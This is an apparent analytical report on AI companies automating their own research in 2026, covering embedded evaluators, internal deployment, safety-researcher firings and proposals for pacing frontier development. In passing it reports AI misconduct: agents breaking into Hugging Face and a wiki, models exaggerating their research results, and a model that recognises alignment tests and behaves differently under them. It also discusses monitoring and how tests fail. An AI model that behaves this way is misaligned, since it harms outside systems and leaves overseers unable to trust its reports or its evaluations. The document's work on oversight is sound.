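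### Models the public has not seen

Most of the outside tests used models that anyone could buy, but the companies' own best models can be considerably stronger. OpenAI, for example, produced its Navier–Stokes proof with a model stronger than the one it had released. The proof concerned one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which asked whether solutions to the equations describing fluid motion always stay smooth in three dimensions.

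A proof is unusually good evidence of what an internal model can do, because mathematicians can check it without access to the model. OpenAI's proof shows that its internal capability was ahead of what the public could use, but not how far ahead the model was at AI research, where many results can't be checked this way and success may depend on choosing the right problem.

The gap between internal and released models makes outside evidence hard to use in an argument with a company. If Epoch AI finds that Fable 5 cannot invent a training method, Anthropic can reply that its latest internal model might. This reply is often reasonable because time horizons are doubling about every four months. But outsiders would have to take it on trust, and a company could say the same thing after every disappointing result.

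### From release to internal deployment

Most earlier disputes were about when customers should get a model. Automated research makes that date less important, because a model can speed up work on its successor as soon as staff start using it. For example, Anthropic's researchers reported their fourfold gain with Mythos Preview in March 2026, before the public had heard of the model, and Anthropic's later decision to hold it back from general release did not slow their work.

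Automating AI research also changes the commercial incentives. A model that improves research is valuable to its developer even if nobody else uses it, whereas a hacking tool earns nothing until somebody can buy it. A company might even prefer to keep a research model to itself so that competitors can't use it. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* warns that the advantage of automating first gives companies "major incentives to take humans out of the loop".

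Slowing internal work is harder than delaying a launch, as OpenAI's own data show. After it restricted work on Astra on 7 August, Astra-class models' use of computing power fell by 59.2% over the following week in the training work it analysed. Researchers moved to other models, which had been using about three times as much computing power. Those models' use rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that discussions about pace should also cover what happens to computing power when new controls take effect.

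OpenAI had restricted Astra because of its hacking ability, so moving to less dangerous models was a sensible response rather than evasion. But a rule meant to slow AI research as a whole would fail if it covered only the newest model. It would have to limit total computing power or what researchers may do with any model.

Internal use can also harm outsiders. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, and Fortune (2026) reported that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, which the company had not disclosed. Product launches are public, but outsiders may not know when a company's staff start using a new model to build the next one. Some have proposed a waiting period before such use begins, but outsiders would need a way to confirm that the company had waited.

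### The case for slowing and the case for continuing

The case for slowing applies even if AI speeds up research without replacing researchers. If capabilities advance twice as fast, they progress as much during a six-week safety review as they used to in twelve weeks. Faster models don't necessarily shorten the review, because people still have to read evidence and make decisions. Anthropic also warned that the rare misaligned behaviour in present models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lost control. OpenAI wrote that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

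AI research could accelerate further if better models make researchers faster and those researchers build better models. The present rate would then be a poor guide to next year's. Cotra calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That forecast deserves caution because it assumes that the loop will keep compounding, and by Amdahl's law, the parts of research that AI doesn't speed up could limit the overall gain. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

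Those who want to continue can answer that the same models speed up safety research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open safety problem: how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between poor supervision and ideal training in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. However, the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

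Competition is the other main argument for continuing. Anthropic wrote that a pause by one company would change which company led but accomplish much less than a shared pause, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, and expected to slow down itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) overstated this position by describing the company as urging an industrywide pause. In the meantime, Anthropic would continue, which its future shareholders would also want.

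Much of the disagreement is about whether AI helps safety research as much as capabilities research. The outside tests give some reason to think it helps safety research less. Models do best when a computer can score the result. Developers have many such scores for capability, but the most important safety questions, such as whether a model is hiding its aims, have no known correct answers to score against. The supervision experiment succeeded partly because its designers had found a way to score it. A model that exaggerates its results, as Fable 5 and Sol did for Epoch AI, is also more dangerous in safety work, where a false report of success could lead a company to train or release a model it should not.

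This evidence supports slowing internal use more than it supports continuing at full speed, even though no model can yet run an AI laboratory. The competition argument is a serious objection to one company stopping alone for long, but a much weaker objection to checking a model's work more carefully before letting it help build the next one. A company that skips those checks may be building on wrong results.

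## Who may check a company's claims

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. If that was the reason, the dispute was partly about how much an outside evaluator may learn from the people who build a model.

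### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported the firings on 1 October. OpenAI told the newspaper that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). They had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation that OpenAI did not name. In a post eight days later, OpenAI said they had violated "clear policies" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

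The researchers replied in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three of them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

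The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Korbak could have had the job of talking to METR and still have told METR something that a rule forbade. The two sides mainly disagree about whether there was a clear rule. According to the letter, employees can only guess what is allowed if conduct "considered normal last month" is now grounds for dismissal.

OpenAI did not disclose what information the three had mishandled, who received it, or whether all three had done the same thing. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether this was a serious leak or an ordinary technical exchange. OpenAI's silence isn't evidence for either, because a company can hardly publish confidential material to prove that somebody leaked it.

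The researchers feared that their former colleagues would now be afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, staff who don't know which disclosure was the offence have a reason to tell the next evaluator less. Korbak had studied why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and outsiders usually learn about such problems only from a company's staff. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings exposed the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living, but the argument also applies to routine conversations with evaluators, which whistleblower laws may not cover because they protect people who report a danger or a breach of the law.

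### What each level of access can settle

Outsiders can check a milestone with anything from a published table of scores to a desk inside the company.

| What the outsider gets | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Whether the claim fits the company's own numbers and definitions | Whether the numbers are right |
| The released model | That the model has an ability, if it succeeds | Abilities behind the safeguards, and stronger models inside the company |
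| The finished model before release, sometimes without safeguards | The same, before customers have it | What earlier versions did, and how staff used them |
| The unredacted risk report, with answers to questions | Whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion | Evidence the company left out |
| The best internal models | What those models can do at that time | How the company trains, monitors and uses them |
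| Work inside the company | Whether the public account matches internal records and what staff say | Whatever the company still withholds |

Most of METR's measurements, such as the time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues reported, come from released models. The British government's AI Security Institute often gets a finished model somewhat before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that neither kind of access is enough. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on procedures around the model, such as whether monitors cover every use of it. The Hugging Face incident happened long before there was a finished model to test.

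A reviewer who can question the company may find that a claim is right but badly supported. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic shared some non-public material with METR for its review of the company's February 2026 argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR also used evidence from its review of an earlier report, for which it had received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

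Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes this as a pilot exercise on the risk of misaligned agents inside the companies. When an outside evaluator has such access, a company can no longer respond to a disappointing test result by saying it has a better model internally. But the assessment covered four weeks, and stronger models soon followed.

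### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company with access like an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this commitment as the first step in a wider plan for slowing frontier development. The original essay compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

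Anthropic first announced a partner for embedded evaluation, the consulting company Accenture, on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. No standards existed yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

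Anthropic then announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to redact some sensitive information.

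METR published two documents about Anthropic on 5 November. It had started the work in August, two months before the announcement of employee-like access, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny reports that METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on computing power, headcount and AI use. But Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The work therefore shows what deep access to data can achieve, but it is not yet a full trial of embedding.

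One assessment was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Another challenged the company's reading of a milestone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

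The public version of Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. According to Brinsa, Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, whose opinion does not bind Anthropic, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

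Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of the hidden evidence. This takes more trust than clear-cut evidence would, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

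### OpenAI's narrower terms

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give embedded evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI chose what each would examine. METR, for example, would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, using saved versions of the model and records from training and monitoring.

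Apollo's part shows how an evaluator can turn a vague assurance into something it can refute. A team of six will spend four months on four claims about whether OpenAI's models secretly work against their developer:

- training did not reward such behaviour;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

A single well-documented attempt during internal use would refute the third claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around claims like these, and draws on auditing in other high-stakes industries. It also warns that these assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

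Apollo faces considerable restrictions on what it can publish. According to its statement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps one employee's mistaken remark from becoming a published finding, but it also lets OpenAI withhold inconvenient facts that are undocumented, although Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The October dismissals make this rule more troubling because staff may already be reluctant to talk.

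*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also asked, in principles it published in September, for time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Delaying publication is ordinary practice for security flaws. But if a finding about what a model can do is delayed long enough, the public could learn of it only after the release it might have affected.

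Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers said the same. They are right about the pledge, because access to selected models and records, for a purpose agreed in advance, is much less than an employee has. It is still more than OpenAI's outside testers usually had before, and OpenAI calls it a first phase.

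### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when it suspects someone is testing it. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than its other recent models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In December the UK's AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that in more than 90% of cases an early version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

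A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. But Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 reached outside its test environment far less often than Mythos 5 had. This could be because of better training or because the newer model was better at recognising tests, and the two rates alone are not enough to tell which.

A model can behave better when it detects signs of a test, which weakens claims that it is safe. This doesn't weaken the evidence from a successful outside test of a difficult ability, such as attacking a browser, because a model can't fake a working attack.

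Embedded evaluators can partly avoid this problem by studying records of a model's ordinary work inside the company, which gives it fewer signs that it is being tested. They can also compare the finished model with earlier versions from training. Outsiders who have access only to the product can't use either method.

### How far an announcement should move an outsider

A rough calculation shows why the source of a claim matters so much. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a company announces that its new model can do a junior researcher's job, and an outsider had previously thought this 20% likely, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the claim is true, the company would announce it 90% of the time. But the company wants investors and recruits, and it wrote the definition itself, so it would make the same announcement 45% of the time if the claim were false. Bayes' rule gives the outsider's new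 odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if false)

The announcement multiplies the odds by 90/45 = 2. They rise from 1 to 4 to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%.

An independent evaluator then tests the model. A model that can do the job passes 80% of the time, and one that can't passes 10% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that the model can do the job by 8, to 4 to 1, which raises the probability to 80%. A fail multiplies the odds by 20/90, to 1 to 9, which lowers the probability to 10%, less than it was before the company made its claim.

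An outsider should give the test that much weight only if the company can't influence the test's errors. If the company picked the tasks and chose which results the evaluator saw, a model without the ability might pass 40% of the time. A pass would then only double the odds that the model has the ability, and the outsider's estimate should rise no higher than 50%.

An announcement is stronger evidence when it goes against the company's interests. Suppose reaching the milestone meant a long delay and expensive safeguards, so that the company would announce it 60% of the time if it had reached it and 3% of the time if it hadn't. The announcement would multiply the original odds by 20, raising an outsider's estimate that the claim is true from 20% to 83% without any test. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra was partly an admission of this kind, though it also advertised the model. For the same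 reason, a denial is weak evidence when crossing a threshold would bring new obligations, so Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" deserved some skepticism even before METR saw the private report.

### Objections to wider access

Letting more people see an unreleased model makes leaks more likely. Companies can reduce this risk by making evaluators work on site with company equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do in some form. METR published its own approach to protecting confidential information in February 2026. Outsiders can also make a company more secure. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

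Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because evidence about how fast a company is improving its models may also help its competitors improve theirs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites details of computing power and training as examples of what the company can't publish. Anthropic's solution is to let evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. That is a fair compromise for the public, but a government deciding whether to restrict a model needs more than those conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the full METR report without revealing it to rivals.

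The most serious objection is that the evaluators depend on the companies. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture and conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, only free use of the company's models, which it used mostly for data analysis.

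Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, and quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR had too few staff to check Anthropic.

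METR's reports weaken part of this criticism. They called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and questioned the company's reading of its own threshold in November, which an evaluator unwilling to embarrass Anthropic is unlikely to have done. The staffing complaint is harder to dismiss, because the equivalent of two and a half people has to cover a company whose research is speeding up.

Gyges also objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and METR's candour doesn't change that. Anthropic invited METR in and can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors because it dislikes their report.

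## The 2026 dispute over slowing frontier development

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as the first part of a plan to slow frontier development. Competitors are unlikely to keep a promise to slow down if nobody can check whether the others are keeping it. The argument about speed was already public by then. It had grown out of AI companies' discoveries that year that their models could break out of a test and attack other organisations, and that the models were speeding up the research that produced their successors.

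### The July letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei was among its 1,134 signatories that day, who came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller developers such as Thinking Machines (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The total passed 1,200 the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

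The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it ever became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who thought AI should currently advance as fast as possible could have signed, so the number of names does not show how many employees wanted a slower pace.

OpenAI supported the letter in similarly conditional terms. It said in a statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Sam Altman sounded more worried. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. In the prisoner's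 dilemma of the title, the labs would all be better off if they all held back, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do.

### Amodei's September essay

In June, Amodei had published policy recommendations alongside an Anthropic proposal for a law on testing frontier models. On 12 September he went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

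METR's November estimate of Anthropic's progress supported the first reason, but in September readers had to take it largely on trust.

Amodei thought the pause that some people called for in 2023 would have made little sense. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or attack anything, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can teach researchers a great deal. He believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would continue training but take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

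His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
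3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the call, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Axios reported in December that Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had also backed it. These leaders could agree with the second and third steps without giving anything up until somebody proposed a particular limit.

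### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump had adopted for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

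- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering this.

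A company could adopt all four layers and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed. The layers also don't necessarily give an outside auditor the same access as an employee, though Amodei later wrote that the Accord "advocated similar steps" to his own. The companies' agreement to meet regularly to set standards may matter more for pace, because it gives them a government-approved forum to discuss a shared limit. Altman cited that agreement in November when OpenAI proposed such a limit.

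### What Anthropic proposed and did in November

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes most of the details:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it begins to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
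2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company must admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait considerably.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

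The government would be able to block a public release, a training run or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wanted a defined procedure for this, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He had a particular reason to ask for one, because his company had received a secret order to withdraw two models in June.

The fourth principle would change how companies work the most, because it limits internal use. But the wait would apply only to a model with "significantly greater" capabilities. If the developer decides which models qualify, it could avoid the wait by upgrading its research model in many small steps.

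Amodei also described three measures that Anthropic was already taking. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable ones.

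*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the training delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard than the company could then meet.

Although outsiders can see whether Anthropic releases a model, they cannot see when it would have started a training run without a pause. StanislavKrym (2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter there wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and was moving its computing power to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that lying publicly about this would invite a whistleblower. An embedded evaluator could settle the question by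 comparing the delay with the company's earlier schedules.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

Companies cannot share a limit on progress without a way to measure progress. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, and there are *N* of them, then

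log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

A lower score means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token about a 37% chance.

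Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" when models reached scores of about 0.68 to 0.70. He did not know what those capabilities would be, and wrote that OpenAI might not yet be testing for them. He also expected models to become harder to audit. He therefore wanted companies to agree on a score and not pass it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

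Unlike a safety framework's threshold, this limit would not require anyone to predict which dangerous ability will appear. OpenAI published its own scores to start the discussion, although Pachocki acknowledged that they would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for publishing them anyway and called on Anthropic to publish its scores too. He noted that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a particular one. Publishing the scores also advertised OpenAI's progress, since they showed a large recent improvement and an unreleased model that was even better.

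The number is hard to compare between companies because each divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with logarithms that add up to −90 for each. If the first splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 130, they score 0.90 and 0.69. The second appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone, although it predicts no better. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would bind Anthropic sooner. OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right that it is easy, because dividing by characters instead of tokens removes this distortion.

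A harder problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little by OpenAI's own scores. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason through problems, so a limit on perplexity would have missed it.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how fast progress would continue under such a limit. He compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Progress at fixed perplexity was therefore 52% as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies,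 a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure it would, particularly if a limit pushed companies to concentrate on post-training.

Companies could also game the measure. Ivanov noted that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable. A developer might find subtler ways to worsen its model's score without losing useful abilities. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its measurements on its private code. A shared limit would need text that no company had trained on and an outsider to run the test.

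Pachocki left open what the first limit would be, how it would be enforced, and what condition would have to be met to pass it. The condition may be the hardest to settle because, as one commenter on Davidmanheim's post argued, nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Ajeya Cotra of METR nonetheless called perplexity a natural metric for many possible schemes, which seems fair if companies use it alongside other measures.

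### Regulatory capture and the companies that might not join

The investor and Trump adviser David Sacks responded to the September essay by saying that companies that wanted to slow down should do so. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents this as a challenge to their claim that they needed the government's help. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks told them to stop asking for anything in return and argued that product liability should discipline AI companies. He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Axios reported in December that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves.

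Anthropic partly answered this challenge by delaying a model without anyone's permission. But a company cannot agree on a limit with its competitors by itself, and Amodei wanted government support for that step.

The charge of capture is stronger against some of the principles than others. Mandatory testing and evaluators cost money, and a rich company can afford them more easily than a new one. A waiting period would mostly burden the company with the most capable model and give its competitors time to catch up. Amodei also opposed using federal law to prevent states from adopting stricter laws, and wrote that complying with the law should not protect companies from liability. A company trying to escape stricter rules would normally want both the limit on states and the protection from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei on both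 points, and thought liability was vital but insufficient on its own. One reason is that a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

Karpf also distrusted Amodei's motives but drew a different conclusion. He agreed that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself on Amodei's terms. The November principles partly meet this objection because they would give a government agency power over the companies, including Anthropic.

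Meta complicates any shared limit. Some of its employees signed the July letter and Zuckerberg signed the Accord, but neither Karpf nor Axios named him among the leaders who backed Amodei's call to slow down. Open Magazine reported that he spoke at the White House about audits, controls and public confidence. A company can support all three without delaying a model. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to wait and Meta did not, Meta could use the time to catch up.

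### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supported much of the November essay but calculated with its model that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the delayed run can start with better methods. Lifland thought the estimate was slightly too low.

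A waiting period does more, because it stops a new model from immediately speeding up research on the next one. Lifland gives these median estimates:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up as progress accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

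These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. The second row also depends on companies applying the wait to every small improvement, an assumption Lifland called generous. Anthropic has promised the 14-day version only as an experiment, so the actual effect could be smaller.

Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A compute cap would avoid some of the difficulty of deciding which model is dangerous. It would also still apply when researchers switch models, as OpenAI saw in August when researchers who lost access to Astra moved to others. But it would slow harmless research too, unless regulators could separate safety work from capabilities work.

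Given the 2-to-3-day estimate, the training delay is weak evidence of a slower frontier. But if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model weights much harder to steal, the model will still be safer when training begins, even if it arrives at almost the same time.

### China and the case for an international pause

Competition with China is a serious objection to a long American slowdown. Amodei wrote that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In September he had hoped that a slowdown would give alignment research an extra year or two. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a delay that long would eliminate the American lead.

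Amodei's answer is to slow China as well. He wants tighter controls on chip exports, and better security would make American models harder to steal. Mowshowitz agreed that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That advantage is large enough for a delay of a few months. For a two-year delay, export controls would have to slow Chinese developers by at least another year, and Amodei could not be sure that they would.

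Lifland drew the opposite conclusion from the short lead. He thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He recommended that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race, he thought American developers should resume but go as slowly as they could without losing.

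Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Amodei and Lifland mainly disagree about whether making very capable AI safe will take a year or two or many years, and neither estimate has strong evidence behind it. If Lifland is right, Amodei's measures are far too small, but if Amodei is right, a pause would delay large benefits and risk the American lead for little extra safety.

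There is some hope for negotiation, since the White House had taken steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But reporting an incident is much easier than letting a foreign government check how fast domestic companies are training models.

### Must the limits be shared?

Amodei argues that leading companies need to coordinate on limits that apply to all of them, because they are only months apart and one that delays alone puts itself at a large disadvantage.

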